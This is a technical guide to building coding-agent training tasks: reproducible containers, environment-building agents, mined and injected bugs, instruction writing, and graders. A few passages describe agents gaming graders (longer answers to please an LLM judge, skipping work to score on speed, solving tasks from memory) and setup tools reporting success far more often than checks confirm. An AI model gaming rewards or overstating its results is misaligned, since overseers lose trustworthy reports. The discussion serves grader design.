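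A container image doesn't fix everything that a test depends on. If a test calls a live service, its result depends on whoever runs that service, so the builder should replace the service with a local imitation. AgentBug-Smith does this for calls to language models by changing settings in the container. Failures caused by the clock are harder to notice. For example, a test that reads a security certificate may start failing when the certificate expires, unless the builder gives the test a fixed date. Hardware also matters, because a program compiled for one type of processor may not run on another, and numerical results can differ slightly between graphics cards.

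The choice of package versions can change which tasks exist. Mahmud and colleagues moved 1,191 projects from PHP 7.4 to 8.3 and looked for those whose tests passed before the move and failed after it, since these could become migration tasks. Packages from the release date gave 430 candidates, while the newest packages gave 253. But 130 of the extra candidates failed on the same kind of deprecation warning, which a common web framework usually turned into an error, so using release-date packages to get more tasks would mostly add repeats of one problem.

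### The dependency that breaks 11 tests

Suppose the library in the configuration-file task uses an invented package called textfold to split text into lines, and its manifest specifies "textfold>=2.1". The commit dates from March 2024. The builder installs the dependencies in late 2026 and runs the 180 pass-to-pass tests twice on the untouched code. The same 11 tests fail both times, so flakiness is an unlikely cause.

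The builder makes a second image using only package versions released by the commit's date. All 180 tests pass in this image, so the newer versions caused the fault. The two images have different versions of 14 packages.

Trying the packages one at a time could take 14 runs. It is quicker to start from the working image, upgrade seven of them and run the tests. If the 11 failures appear, the cause is among those seven, and otherwise it is among the other seven. Halving the group each time finds a single cause in at most four rounds, and each round needs only an installation and 20 seconds of tests. Here the cause is textfold, whose version 3.0 began removing the newline from each line it returns.

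A final check is to upgrade only textfold in the working image and confirm that the same 11 tests fail with the same errors. This matters because a package manager may upgrade other packages along with the one requested. Mahmud and colleagues used a similar search, called delta debugging, on 349 PHP releases that newer packages had broken. For 334 of them, they found a minimal set of upgrades that triggered the failure, but in 230 cases Composer had also changed packages outside that set.

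The builder should record every package version from the working image in a lock file, because pinning only "textfold==2.4.1" would repair the task today but leave the other 13 packages free to change at the next build. Keeping the lock file outside the repository folder leaves the developers' starting code unchanged. The builder then rebuilds the image from scratch and checks that all 180 tests pass and that the two fail-to-pass tests still fail before the fix and pass after it.

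Deleting the 11 tests would have been easier, but it would have weakened the grader. It would also have left the library partly broken, and a conscientious agent might have spent its time repairing the wrong fault.

### Agents that install dependencies

Language models now do much of this work. *RepoClean* (2026), a benchmark for removing obsolete code, used GPT-5.6 Luna to plan and build its environments and limited each image build to 40 minutes.

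Agents outperform older tools largely because they run commands and read the errors. *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (2026) cites a comparison in which pipreqs, which lists a Python project's packages by reading its code, produced a working environment for 6.0% of projects. Repo2Run, an agent that retries after failed installs, did so for 86.0%.

Guo and colleagues' MEnvAgent divides the work into planning, execution and verification. During planning, one agent reads the repository, another chooses a base image and writes the installation script, and a third writes the test script. During execution, an agent runs the installation and corrects commands as they fail. During verification, an agent runs the tests and decides whether a failure came from the environment or from a wrong test command. It sends its diagnosis back to the planning agents, and this loop runs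 for up to five rounds.

Before building an environment from scratch, MEnvAgent looks for one it has already built for the same repository. It prefers one for the same version and otherwise takes the closest newer one. In an example from Home Assistant, a home automation project, the tests stopped because the package pyrainbird was missing, and the agent added one command to install it. The command didn't specify a version, so a later build could install a different one. A builder should correct this by pinning the version. On Python projects with ten tasks each, reusing environments raised the share of tasks whose tests passed from 40.5% to 59.0% and cut the average time from 71 minutes to 39. The saving depends on several tasks sharing one environment, which the next section discusses.

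Guo and colleagues tested MEnvAgent on 1,000 tasks in ten languages. For 38.4% of tasks, averaged over two models (Kimi-K2 and Gemini 3 Flash), it built an environment in which the tests failed before the fix and passed after it. SWE-Factory, an earlier system, did so for 29.8% and took 104 minutes per task, compared with 60 for MEnvAgent. When the tests only had to pass after the fix, MEnvAgent's success rate rose to 49.0%. More than a fifth of the environments that met this looser standard therefore couldn't reproduce the bug and would have been useless as tasks.

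With Gemini 3 Flash, MEnvAgent succeeded on 61% of Python and Go tasks, but only 37% of Java tasks and 7% of C++ tasks. The most common cause of failure in C++ was running out of memory during compilation, at 22%, followed by unusual build systems at 20% and very large dependencies at 18%. A higher memory limit during the build would help with the memory failures, but a better model may not.

DockSmith instead trains a model for the job. The AI company StepFun started from Qwen3-Coder-30B, a small open-weight coding model, and trained it on records of successful Docker builds. In *DOCKSMITH*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026) describe removing long, repetitive attempts and favouring harder builds. On Multi-Docker-Eval, a benchmark of 334 tasks in nine languages, the model's success rate rose from 19.46% to 39.72% by the same fail-to-pass standard. DeepSeek-v3.1, a much larger model, scored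 37.72% in the same harness, and Claude Sonnet 4 scored 35.53%.

DockSmith submitted an environment for 58.28% of tasks, and roughly a third of those submissions were wrong. Its errors per attempt fell from 11.8 to 6.7. The original model often added the new tests and then restored the repository's files, which silently deleted the tests. Errors of this kind fell by 79%.

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether practice at building environments helps with other work. They trained models on ordinary coding attempts, with and without records of Docker builds. With equal amounts of both, scores rose by 2.25 points on SWE-bench Verified, a set of Python bug fixes, and by 2.09 points on a multilingual version. The largest gain on Terminal-Bench 2.0 was 3.37 points, with half as much Docker data as coding data. Using twice as much Docker data as coding data slightly lowered the bug-fixing scores.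 The gains are small and may come partly from extra training, because the researchers added the Docker records to a fixed amount of coding data.

*Speculative Forking* (Shi, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that reduces waiting by trying several base images at once and preparing a repair while a slow command is still running. On a database project written in Go, an ordinary agent took 28.5 minutes, including 19 minutes of waiting before it found that Go was missing. The new system predicted the problem and finished in 11.4 minutes. On Multi-Docker-Eval, it beat the strongest competing system by 6.4 to 12.0 percentage points, depending on the model.

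### What counts as a working environment

In November 2026, Cheng, Low and colleagues reported that their system, EnvAgent, built working environments for an average of 43.5 of 54 repositories. Codex and Claude Code, the coding agents from OpenAI and Anthropic, averaged 23.5 with the same models. To count as working, an image needed only to build and run without a critical error.

The researchers also wrote 2,108 checks of whether the right tools, settings and functions were present. Their combined score is the share of images that ran multiplied by the weighted share of checks those images passed. EnvAgent scored 62.02, while Codex and Claude Code averaged 24.19. Dividing the combined scores by the shares that ran shows that the running images passed about 67% to 82% of the checks for EnvAgent, depending on the model, and 43% to 67% for Codex and Claude Code. Many of the environments that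 ran were therefore incomplete.

The comparison was also lopsided. Codex and Claude Code received a short prompt asking for a Dockerfile, with no instruction to build it and repair the errors. They spent 23 to 84 seconds per repository on average, while EnvAgent spent 12 to 43 minutes repeatedly building and revising. With Claude Opus 4, EnvAgent cost $10.50 per repository, compared with $0.58 for the short prompt. The researchers chose GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1-mini, Claude Opus 4 and Claude Haiku 3.5 as cheap models, so that a strong one wouldn't hide differences between the systems. All four were old by the time the results appeared. The test is good evidence that repairing a Dockerfile works better than writing it once, but little evidence of how Codex or Claude Code would do with a current model and time to try again.

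Zhou and colleagues tested Claude Code under more favourable conditions. They compared eight setups on 100 Python repositories, all using the model qwen3.5-plus with a one-hour limit. One agent then looked for faults in each finished environment, and a second checked the faults it reported. Claude Code passed on 73% of the repositories, and the researchers' own system, SetupX, passed on 92%. Without its library of past failures and repairs, SetupX scored 82%. Replacing its model with the more expensive Claude Opus 4.6 left the score at 92%. Zhou and colleagues also designed the judging procedure, which may favour their system.

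| Test | What counts as success | Reported score |
|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues' 1,000 tasks | Tests fail before the fix and pass after it | MEnvAgent, 38.4% |
| Multi-Docker-Eval, 334 tasks | The same | DockSmith, 39.72% |
| SetupBench, 54 repositories | A command chosen for the repository succeeds | HerAgent, 70.4% |
| Zhou and colleagues' 100 repositories | A checking agent confirms no setup fault | SetupX, 92% |
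| Cheng, Low and colleagues' 54 repositories | The image builds and runs | EnvAgent, 81% |

The repositories and models differ, so the table can't be used to rank the systems. It does show that scores are much lower where the environment has to reproduce a particular bug. Repo2Run scored 86.0% on its own benchmark, where the test program only has to list the tests for an environment to be accepted. Its score fell to between 24% and 27% on the Python tasks that Guo and colleagues scored by running tests before and after a fix.

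A setup tool's own report of success is even weaker evidence. Zhou and colleagues found that three specialised tools reported success 23 to 52 percentage points more often than the checking agents confirmed it. For one tool, 90% of repositories passed an automatic scan for missing packages, but only 38% passed when an agent tried to load the packages inside the container.

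## Generating task instances

Once the image works, the builder can produce tasks in four ways: by undoing a change that programmers have already made, breaking working code on purpose, setting goals inside an artificial application, or paying experts to write tasks from scratch.

### Mining merged changes

A merged pull request already contains most of a task, as in the configuration-file example, and SWE-bench made it standard to build tasks this way. The code just before the change is the starting state, edits to non-test files become the reference solution, and edits to test files go into the grader. If the pull request closes an issue (a bug report or request on the project's page), the issue's text can become the instruction.

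Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Immersion in the GitHub Universe*, automated nearly all of it with language models and produced 100,000 Python tasks. Their pipeline, Scale-SWE, starts from the 15,000 most downloaded packages on Python's public index and 9,062 repositories from a search for projects with at least 500 stars and five contributors. The researchers removed repositories that appear in SWE-bench Verified and those without a permissive licence. A language model then read each README and rejected tutorials, lists of links, thin wrappers around outside services, and projects that need a graphics card. Excluding projects that need a graphics card keeps the hardware requirements low, but it also means the tasks give little practice with code for training neural networks.

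Next, a model classified each pull request as "suitable" or "unsuitable" based on its title, description, merge message and code change. The prompt included instructions to reject changes that touched only documentation, comments, formatting, lock files or a single constant.

| Stage of Scale-SWE | Number left |
|---|---|
| Candidate repositories from both sources | About 23,000 |
| Repositories after the licence, overlap and README filters | About 5,200 |
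| Pull requests merged into their main branches | About 6 million |
| Pull requests that the model judged suitable | About 1 million |
| Tasks with a working environment, tests and instruction | About 100,000 |

An average repository therefore had about 1,150 merged pull requests, of which about 190 passed the model's filter and 19 became tasks.

Building 190 environments per repository would have cost too much, so an agent built them for at most ten pull requests in each. Every other pull request used the environment built for the pull request with the nearest number, since nearby numbers usually mean nearby dates. If the tests failed there, Zhao and colleagues discarded the pull request. This saves money but probably loses many good tasks, especially changes made just after a project switched to new dependencies.

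Many pull requests come without usable tests. For these, a second agent wrote between two and ten tests. It ran them first on the fixed code, where all had to pass, and then on the old code, where all had to fail. It was prompted to call the library's existing public functions and avoid any that the fix had introduced. If a test crashed on the old code because it imported a missing name, the agent had to rewrite it. A third agent wrote the instruction.

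Four doctoral students checked 100 random tasks and found 94 valid. With a sample that small, the true share of faulty tasks could be anywhere from about 3% to 12%, or 3,000 to 12,000 tasks in the whole set.

Mining also works outside Python. *SWE-rebench V2* (Badertdinov, Nekrashevich et al., 2026) covered 20 languages and kept only pull requests that closed an issue and changed tests. About 580,000 candidates from 21,000 repositories yielded 32,079 tasks from 3,617 repositories. The researchers worked out how to install each repository using its most recent candidate, then reused that procedure for its other candidates. They ran each candidate three times and dropped it if the results changed. They also required three language models to agree that the issue text was clear enough to work from.

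Requiring an issue excludes most of a project's history. *R2E-Gym* (Jain, Singh et al., 2025) instead started from individual commits and had a model write the instructions. This produced 8,135 tasks, over 2.5 times as many as issues alone would have provided. Badertdinov and colleagues later added more than 120,000 tasks in a similar way, from pull requests with no linked issue.

The typical defect in a mined task is a mismatch between the instruction and the tests, because programmers wrote them at different times for different readers. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives an example from SymPy, a mathematics library. One pull request fixed three faults in a function, and its tests covered all three, but the task's instruction came from an issue that described only one. Models often fixed the described fault and failed the tests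 for the other two.

### Injecting bugs into working code

Mining needs a working environment for each old commit. *SWE-smith* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2025) instead built one environment per repository, at its latest commit, and created hundreds of bugs inside it. An agent had up to 100 steps to install the project and run its tests. A person checked the result and kept the repository if more than 80% of the tests passed.

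The researchers then made candidate bugs in five ways. They kept a candidate only if it broke at least one previously passing test and the tests finished within two minutes.

| Method | How it makes a bug | Candidates that broke a test | Cost per candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted edit | A model reads a function and adds a bug | 56.0% | 0.38 cents |
| Rewrite | A model sees only the function's header and description, and writes the body anew | 35.0% | 3.93 cents |
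| Fixed rules | A program removes a loop, changes an operator or makes a similar edit | 40.2% | Almost nothing |
| Reversed pull request | A model undoes an old change in the current code | 33.8% | 5.53 cents |
| Combination | A program merges bugs from the same file or module | 96.9% | Almost nothing |

The original code serves as the reference solution, so no one has to write one. A model wrote the issue text from the bug, the source of one broken test and the test output. The set has 50,137 tasks from 128 repositories, cost $1,360 and took one researcher about 20 hours. The $1,360 included issue text for only 10,000 tasks, and writing it for the rest would have cost about $1,000 more. Tasks from the same repository share one environment, which kept storage to 295 gigabytes. Yang and colleagues estimate that a separate image for each task would have needed 50 to 150 terabytes.

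Fixed rules need a safeguard because a random edit may do nothing or stop the code from running. In *SWE-Hub* (2026), a program finds a suitable piece of code, checks that the planned edit makes sense there (for example, that a function contains a loop before removing one), and then edits that exact position. In the configuration-file library, such a program could change the condition that ends the loop over lines so that the library always skips the last line.

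The main weakness of injected bugs is that they may not resemble the mistakes programmers make. Yang and colleagues trained a small model separately on 507 successful rollouts from each of four methods and tested it on SWE-bench Verified. It scored 9.2% when trained on reversed pull requests, 8.8% on rewrites, 8.6% on fixed rules and 5.7% on prompted edits. The margins of error were 1.5 to 1.8 points, so only the prompted edits were clearly worse. A model asked to add a bug tends to make a small, isolated change (the median was three lines). When it rewrites a function instead, it makes mistakes by accident, as a person would.

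In *SWE-at-Scale*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried to make more realistic bugs by training a model on real ones. They reversed 13,407 bug fixes from 688 repositories, so that the model saw the correct file and learned to write the change that reintroduced the bug. In a second version, the model described the bug in words, and another model made the edit without being told that it was meant to break the code. With up to five attempts per file, the first version produced a usable bug for 72.6% of files and the second for 94.0%.

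Three engineers compared each artificial bug with a real one from SWE-bench Verified and chose the one they were more likely to see at work. By majority vote, they chose the artificial bug 55.9% of the time for the first version and 61.2% for the second, so they evidently couldn't pick out the real ones. The first version used about 17,000 tokens per task, compared with 2.29 million for BugPilot, an earlier method that asks an agent to add a feature and keeps any bugs it introduces by accident.

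Bugs from the second version were also hard to fix. GPT-5.4-mini solved 16.8% of them, compared with 69.6% of SWE-bench Verified. Incomplete instructions may explain some of that difference. As in SWE-smith, the model that wrote the instructions saw the source of only one broken test, and a bug may break several. The risk of leaving something out is greatest for SWE-smith's combined bugs, which break a median of 15 tests, because the issue text may describe one bug and omit another.

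Injection also depends on the project's existing tests, because a realistic bug that no test catches gets discarded. A later section covers the wrong fixes that the graders in SWE-smith and R2E-Gym reward, along with other exploits.

Researchers disagree on how well artificial bugs train a model. Zhao and colleagues used the same procedure to train a model on successful rollouts from each of three task sets. The model scored 64.0% on SWE-bench Verified when trained on Scale-SWE, 54.6% on SWE-smith and 54.8% on SWE-Gym. They concluded that real changes are inherently more effective. But Scale-SWE draws on 5,200 repositories, SWE-smith on 128 and SWE-Gym on 11, so the variety of projects could explain the result just as well. SWE-Gym's weak score supports this explanation, since its tasks are all mined from real changes, though it also has far fewer tasks. In Yang and colleagues' comparison,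 where every method drew on the same pool of repositories, rewrites and fixed rules did about as well as reversed pull requests.

### Building an application and generating goals in it

Office work rarely leaves a public history of changes that a builder could undo to make tasks, so the builder has to create both the application and the tasks. Li and colleagues distinguish environments that run on code from those in which a neural network predicts the result of each action. Code is the safer basis for rewards because a grader can check the exact state. They also describe how builders have moved from starting with particular tasks, to modelling real systems, to inventing entire environments from scratch.

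To create a hypothetical expense system, the builder first defines a database with tables for employees, trips, receipts and expense reports. The builder next writes the tools, which are functions the agent can call to search for receipts, attach one to a report, or submit a report for approval. The tools enforce the company's rules, such as a ban on managers approving their own expenses. The builder then fills the database with consistent records, so that every receipt has an owner and every trip has dates.

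To generate a goal, a program picks a sequence of tool calls that the rules allow, runs it on a copy of the database and saves the result. The sequence becomes the reference solution, and the differences between the original database and the saved copy are the changes the grader checks for. A language model then describes the outcome in ordinary words, such as "Put Priya Nair's March taxi receipts on her Berlin report and submit it." Replaying the sequence on a fresh copy confirms that the goal is reachable.

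The application accounts for most of the cost, so each extra task is cheap. A $20,000 website clone that supports 400 tasks adds $50 to the cost of each task.

Goals made this way can be ambiguous, unrealistic or repetitive. If the database has two employees called Priya Nair, the instruction fits two different outcomes, but the grader accepts only one. A random sequence may produce a request that no one would make, such as approving a report and then deleting it. The easiest mistake to miss is treating many versions of one task as a varied set. With 40 employees and 12 months, a program can write 480 versions of the taxi request, but all of them use the same few tool calls.

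### Commissioning tasks from experts

Experts can write tasks that have no public solution. In July 2026, Huang, Lee, Tng and Ge released DeepSWE, which has 113 such tasks on 91 open-source repositories in five programming languages. They wrote new reference solutions and never merged them into the projects. They also based the graders on the request, whereas a mined task inherits tests written for one particular fix. The tasks are harder than mined ones, and GPT-5.4-mini solved 24.3% of them in Chen and colleagues' comparison.

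*ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues, 2026) describes the authoring process for a similar set of 100 tasks in more detail. Engineers from the freelance network Toptal first submitted a short draft with the repository and exact commit, the request, and a grading plan. A reviewer had to approve the draft before the engineer built anything. Reviewers rejected drafts that were unreadable, prescribed an implementation, had no grading plan, or proposed a problem the engineer hadn't solved.

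After approval, each engineer built the environment, solution and grader, and ran a frontier model on the task five times. The engineers could use AI to set up the environment, but not to think of the task or solve it. They could not reuse an employer's code or a bug that someone had already fixed in public. Nearly all the tasks require a new change to a recent version of a public project.

Thirty-nine engineers took part, but the final tasks came from only 17 of them. The recorded reasons for rejecting submitted tasks were mostly basic: four untested reference solutions, three weak or broken graders, three tasks or repositories that were too small, two incomplete submissions and one impossible task. The final tasks are large. The median request has 148 words and the median solution changes 471 lines, while the median Scale-SWE task adds 43 lines.

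The project's guidelines also distinguish fair from unfair difficulty. A task can fairly be hard because it spans several modules, involves a real trade-off, depends on conventions the agent can discover in the repository, or requires early decisions that constrain later ones. It is unfair if a necessary fact appears nowhere, or if the grader accepts only one implementation that the request doesn't hint at. Vrdoljak and colleagues advise task authors to combine two kinds of work, such as making code faster while preserving its error handling, because tasks with only one kind are usually too easy.

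Expert authors can still leave out requirements, perhaps because they know the code too well to notice what a stranger would need. *TestJack* (2026) reports unclear requests in 29 of DeepSWE's 113 tasks. It counts a request as unclear if it left out a requirement that most of the otherwise successful models then skipped. Paying experts is also the slowest and usually the most expensive way to get tasks, so it suits benchmarks and a small supply of difficult training tasks better than bulk training data.

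### Writing the instruction

An instruction has to state every behaviour that the grader checks without giving away the solution. *Well-Specified and Well-Tested?* (2026) treats a task as underspecified if the agent needs information that appears only in the reference solution or the tests. The builder can check for this by going through the fail-to-pass tests line by line and asking where the agent could have learned each expected result. The instruction doesn't need to mention existing tests if they are in the repository, since the agent can read and run them.

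A task's tests can require details that are missing from the issue the agent is given. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes a task from scikit-learn, a machine learning library, in which a user reports that a setting called "copy" has no effect and asks whether they have missed something. The test requires the library to warn that the setting is deprecated, in an exact sentence that includes two version numbers. The developers settled on that sentence while discussing the pull request, which the agent never sees.

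The configuration-file task has the same problem. Suppose the upstream issue reads: "My last setting is ignored. The file ends with timeout = 30, but the program runs with no timeout." The first fail-to-pass test checks that the timeout is 30. The second also requires the exact warning "Configuration file has no final newline", which the issue never mentions.

| Instruction | Text | Effect |
|---|---|---|
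| Says too little | My last setting is ignored. The file ends with timeout = 30, but the program runs with no timeout. | A correct repair fails the second test because it gives no warning |
| Says too much | In reader.py, the loop in split_lines stops at the last newline. If the text doesn't end with one, add it before the loop. Then warn "Configuration file has no final newline". | The agent can copy out the fix without looking for the fault |
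| Says enough | load() drops the last line of a configuration file that has no final newline. It should read that line like any other, so a file ending in timeout = 30 gives a timeout of 30. It should also issue a UserWarning that reads "Configuration file has no final newline". | The agent knows what both tests expect and still has to find the fault |

Quoting the warning is fair because its wording gives no clue to the repair. The builder could also loosen the test to accept any sensible warning, but that changes the grader.

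Names cause the same problem as messages. In a task from pylint, a tool that checks Python code, the tests import a function called get_annotation that exists only in the reference solution. OpenAI found that many valid solutions fail at the import because the issue never mentions the name. To avoid this, Badertdinov and colleagues have a model list the functions and classes that the tests use, with their inputs and a short description. For *SWE-Bench Pro*, Deng, Da and colleagues (2025) had people check every task and add enough context to make it solvable.

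But added detail can give away the answer. Dan and colleagues found instructions in SWE-Bench Pro that described the reference solution file by file, or copied expected values from the tests. *Longtail-SWE* (2026) used an agent to blank out such hints in 56 of its 202 tasks.

Too much information in the instruction can also teach a model bad habits. When Yang and colleagues trained a model with failing tests as instructions, it tried to reproduce the bug in only 127 of 500 later tasks, because it had learned to rely on a ready-made test. A model trained with ordinary issue text tried to reproduce the bug in 379.

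Model-written instructions seem to work about as well as real issues for training. Jain and colleagues trained models on 400 rollouts of each kind, and the models scored 27.8% with synthetic text and 28.0% with real text. They had to give the instruction-writing model the failing tests and their output, because it tended to write generic instructions when given only the code change.

Zhao and colleagues prompt the model to write a report from the user's point of view, with a short script that triggers the bug and the actual and expected results. The report must not include file paths, line numbers or internal function names unless the pull request's description mentions them. If that description is vague, they tell the model to "hallucinate the likely error message" from the code change. It is safer to run the script on the old code and paste in the error it produces.

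In some tasks the two requirements conflict. *SWE-Proof* (2026) describes an issue that proposes capping some threshold values at one, but the real fix puts infinity at the start of the list, and the hidden test checks for that infinity. An instruction that stated the tested behaviour would also reveal the fix. Dan and colleagues discarded tasks whose tests checked how the reference solution happened to be written, which seems the best choice unless the builder is willing to write new tests.

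### Variety, duplicates and overlap with test sets

A task set may teach a model less than its size suggests. Badertdinov and colleagues found that, in common languages, about 20% of repositories supplied about 80% of the mined tasks, so a model trained on all of them would mostly see a small share of the projects. Yang and colleagues tested the effect of repository variety by training models on 700 rollouts from 4, 25, 50 or 100 repositories. Scores rose with the number of repositories, but each increase helped less than the one before. Capping the number of tasks per repository is therefore an easy way to improve a set, at least while other repositories are available.

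Artificial bugs start to repeat sooner than mined ones. Chen and colleagues generated 200 bugs for each of 50 files and removed identical changes. Of the usable bugs from their trained model, 88% were unique, compared with 62% from a prompted general model. Exact matching is a weak test of uniqueness, though, because bugs with different text can be the same mistake.

They also sorted the bugs into types and used entropy to measure the variety within each file. Entropy is the sum of −*p* log₂ *p* over the types, where *p* is the share of the file's bugs that belong to a given type. It is 0 if all the bugs are of one type and 1 if they are split evenly between two types. With 200 attempts per file, the trained model reached 2.06 and the prompted model 1.22.

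Making the model's output more random helped only up to a point. Entropy rose from 0.53 at the lowest setting to 1.17 at a moderate one, then fell to 0.71 at the highest, where only 23% of the bugs were usable.

Training tasks can also overlap with a benchmark, and a model that trains on the benchmark's own tasks will get a misleadingly high score. Builders usually exclude every repository that the benchmark uses, but this can remove many tasks. It cut R2E-Gym from 8,135 tasks to 4,578. It also prevents overlap only with the benchmarks the builder thought of. Zhao and colleagues excluded the repositories in SWE-bench Verified, so Scale-SWE may still overlap with other benchmarks.

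Vrdoljak and colleagues searched more widely, comparing their tasks with 499,647 records from 93 public datasets by commit, task identifier, and similarity of text and code. A language model reviewed the closest pairs. They found no duplicates, though a few tasks changed the same component as a public task in a different way.

None of this helps if the model already remembers the solution from earlier training on public code. One SWE-bench Verified task requires a parameter called edit_only, which isn't mentioned in the instruction. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 remembered from the project's release notes that the parameter was added around the version used in the task. In training, a model that solves a task from memory earns the full reward without learning how to solve the problem. Using recent code reduces this risk. Vrdoljak and colleagues started 82 of their 100 tasks from commits made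 in the two months before they ran their tests.

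## Writing the grader

A grader should pass every solution that satisfies the instruction and fail every other one. Dan and colleagues define a valid task this way. Most builders run a much weaker check, that the original code fails and the reference solution passes. This shows that a model can earn the reward. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* that it doesn't show that every correct solution earns the reward, or that only correct ones do.

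A grader makes a false reject when it fails a correct solution and a false accept when it passes a wrong one. One test suite can easily produce both. False rejects usually come from tests that check for something not in the instruction, and false accepts from tests that leave part of the behaviour unchecked.

### Five kinds of grader

The choice of grader depends mostly on what the agent leaves behind when it finishes.

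| Grader | Suits | Typical false reject | Typical false accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden tests | Code that a test can call | A test needs a name or message that the instruction never gives | No test covers the part that the agent broke or skipped |
| Check of final state | Files, databases, office software | The agent reached the goal by a valid route that leaves different records | The right record exists, but the agent also damaged others |
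| Comparison with a reference output | Questions with one short answer | The right answer in another form | A lucky guess |
| Measured performance | Speed, accuracy, profit | A busy machine makes a fast program look slow | The agent raises the number without improving what it stands for |
| Model with a rubric | Reports, emails, visual design | The judge misreads an unusual but valid answer | The judge believes a confident false statement |

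Hidden tests are the usual choice for code because they take little compute to run and the project's developers have already written most of them. The builder must decide how many of these existing tests to include. The review *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) cites an audit in which 68 of 877 accepted patches failed the developers' wider set of tests. Those false accepts are easy to remove because the tests already exist. But each extra test adds a chance that a crash or flaky result will fail a correct solution, as happened when SWE-Bench Pro's Go graders ran out of memory.

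A check of final state can be as simple as reading a file. *Environments, Benchmarks & Data Generation*, Nous Research's documentation for a training framework, includes a sample grader whose partial credit can go wrong. It returns 1 if the tests pass, and otherwise 0.5 if the solution file contains anything. If every rollout of a hard task failed the tests, training would favour the rollouts that had written anything at all to the solution file. In the expense system from the previous section, the grader should compare the whole database with the expected copy, except for fields that can legitimately differ, such as timestamps. Checking only Priya Nair's receipts would miss an agent that filed them correctly but deleted someone else's.

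Comparing outputs as text can reject correct answers, even in mathematics. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, give the example of a grader that expects (6 − e²)/6e² and rejects 1/e² − 1/6, which is the same number. A program that checks whether two expressions are equal avoids this error. For other kinds of output, the builder has to decide in advance how much rounding to allow and whether order matters.

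Performance scores require a similar decision about how much weight to give each part. In YC-Bench, which Nous Research's framework includes, the agent runs a simulated start-up, and half the score is for survival and half for money. An agent that stays in business without making any money could earn half the reward. When the grader measures speed, the builder should time the reference solution on the same machine and repeat the measurement, because sandboxes that share processors slow one another down. The grader also has to run correctness tests, because a program can get a high speed score by skipping the work.

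A model is the most flexible grader and the easiest to fool. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), by the team that develops Alibaba's Qwen models, describes judges for web pages. When a judge read only the source code, the model being trained could get a higher score by writing longer answers. The team's alternative judge opens the page in a browser and uses it.

A model acting as a judge is a poor substitute for tests that can run. Plesner and colleagues trained Qwen3 8B, a small open-weight model, on short Python problems, using a judge to predict whether each test would pass instead of running it. The trained model's best score was 0.871 with a judge of 30 billion parameters and 0.704 with one of 4 billion, compared with 0.900 when they ran the tests. They trained only once with each judge, but the gap between the two judges' results is too large for chance alone to explain.

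### Expert rubrics as the reward

Where no test can run, a detailed rubric narrows what the judge has to decide. Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues (2026), in *EnterpriseBench CORECRAFT*, used rubrics as the training reward for customer support work. Their environment simulates an online shop for computer parts, with more than 2,500 records and 23 tools. Experts wrote each task and a list of criteria for it, such as whether the reply points out that a power supply is too weak for the customer's graphics card. A language model checked the agent's final reply against each criterion, and the reward was the share of criteria met:

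*r* = criteria met ÷ total criteria

The researchers trained GLM 4.6, a large open-weight model, for one pass over 1,000 tasks, with 16 rollouts per task. They measured progress on another 150 held-out tasks, counting a task as passed only if the model met every criterion.

| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out Corecraft tasks | 25.37% | 36.76% |
| τ²-Bench Retail, customer service | 68.7% | 76.1% |
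| Toolathlon, long tasks across 32 applications | 18.8% | 25.6% |
| BFCL Parallel, several function calls at once | 91.0% | 95.5% |

The gain on Toolathlon is the most reassuring. That benchmark grades by running checks, so a model that had only learned to score well with Corecraft's judge would have gained little there. Mehta and colleagues, who work for the data vendor Surge AI, didn't train on the same tasks with a different reward, so it remains unclear how much the rubrics contributed. They argue that their criteria are too concrete for the judge to misread, but don't report how often the judge agreed with a person.

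Partial credit helps on tasks this hard. If a model rarely meets every criterion, an all-or-nothing reward leaves many groups of rollouts with no success to learn from, whereas rewarding the share of criteria met still separates better attempts from worse ones. The drawback is that this counts every criterion equally, even though some matter more. An agent that meets nine of ten criteria earns 0.9 even if it failed the tenth by refunding a customer who had no right to a refund. A builder can set the reward to 0 when the agent breaks a rule like this.

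Grading only the final reply also leaves the agent's actions unchecked. If the agent writes that it has issued a refund, the judge can't tell from the reply whether it did, so any task that changes records should have a database check as well as a rubric.

### What grader errors do to training

The damage from a given error rate depends on how often the model really solves the task. Let *p* be the true solve rate, *a* the share of wrong solutions that the grader accepts, and *b* the share of correct solutions that it rejects. The share of rollouts that earn the reward is then

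*p*(1 − *b*) + (1 − *p*)*a*

The first term counts correct solutions and the second counts wrong ones, so dividing the second by their sum gives the share of rewarded rollouts that are wrong. The rates used in the table, *a* = 3% and *b* = 20%, are illustrative, not measured.

| True solve rate *p* | Correct and rewarded | Wrong and rewarded | Wrong share of rewarded rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.8% | 3.0% | 79% |
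| 5% | 4.0% | 2.9% | 42% |
| 20% | 16.0% | 2.4% | 13% |
| 50% | 40.0% | 1.5% | 3.6% |

Nearly all the attempts this grader accepts are therefore correct on a task of medium difficulty, but the same grader is almost useless on a very hard task, where wrong attempts far outnumber correct ones. On hard tasks, reducing false accepts also helps more than reducing false rejects. At a solve rate of 5%, removing every false reject would lower the share of accepted attempts that are wrong only from 42% to 36%, while cutting the false accept rate from 3% to 1% would lower it to 19%.

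A model can still learn when 42% of the rewarded rollouts are wrong, provided the errors are random. A correct rollout has an 80% chance of earning the reward and a wrong one has a 3% chance, so on average training favours correct work. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) analyses random errors of this kind. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) summarise its result as showing that learning can succeed as long as a correct rollout is more likely to be rewarded than a wrong one, and that training collapses when it is less likely.

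Plesner and colleagues' experiments partly support this. The researchers reversed every test result in randomly chosen groups of rollouts. Reversing 20% of groups lowered the trained model's score by less than one point out of 100, though the margin of error allows a loss of nearly three. Reversing 30% lowered it by about two points, and reversing 40% lowered it substantially. Errors affecting single rollouts did more harm than errors affecting whole groups at the same rate.

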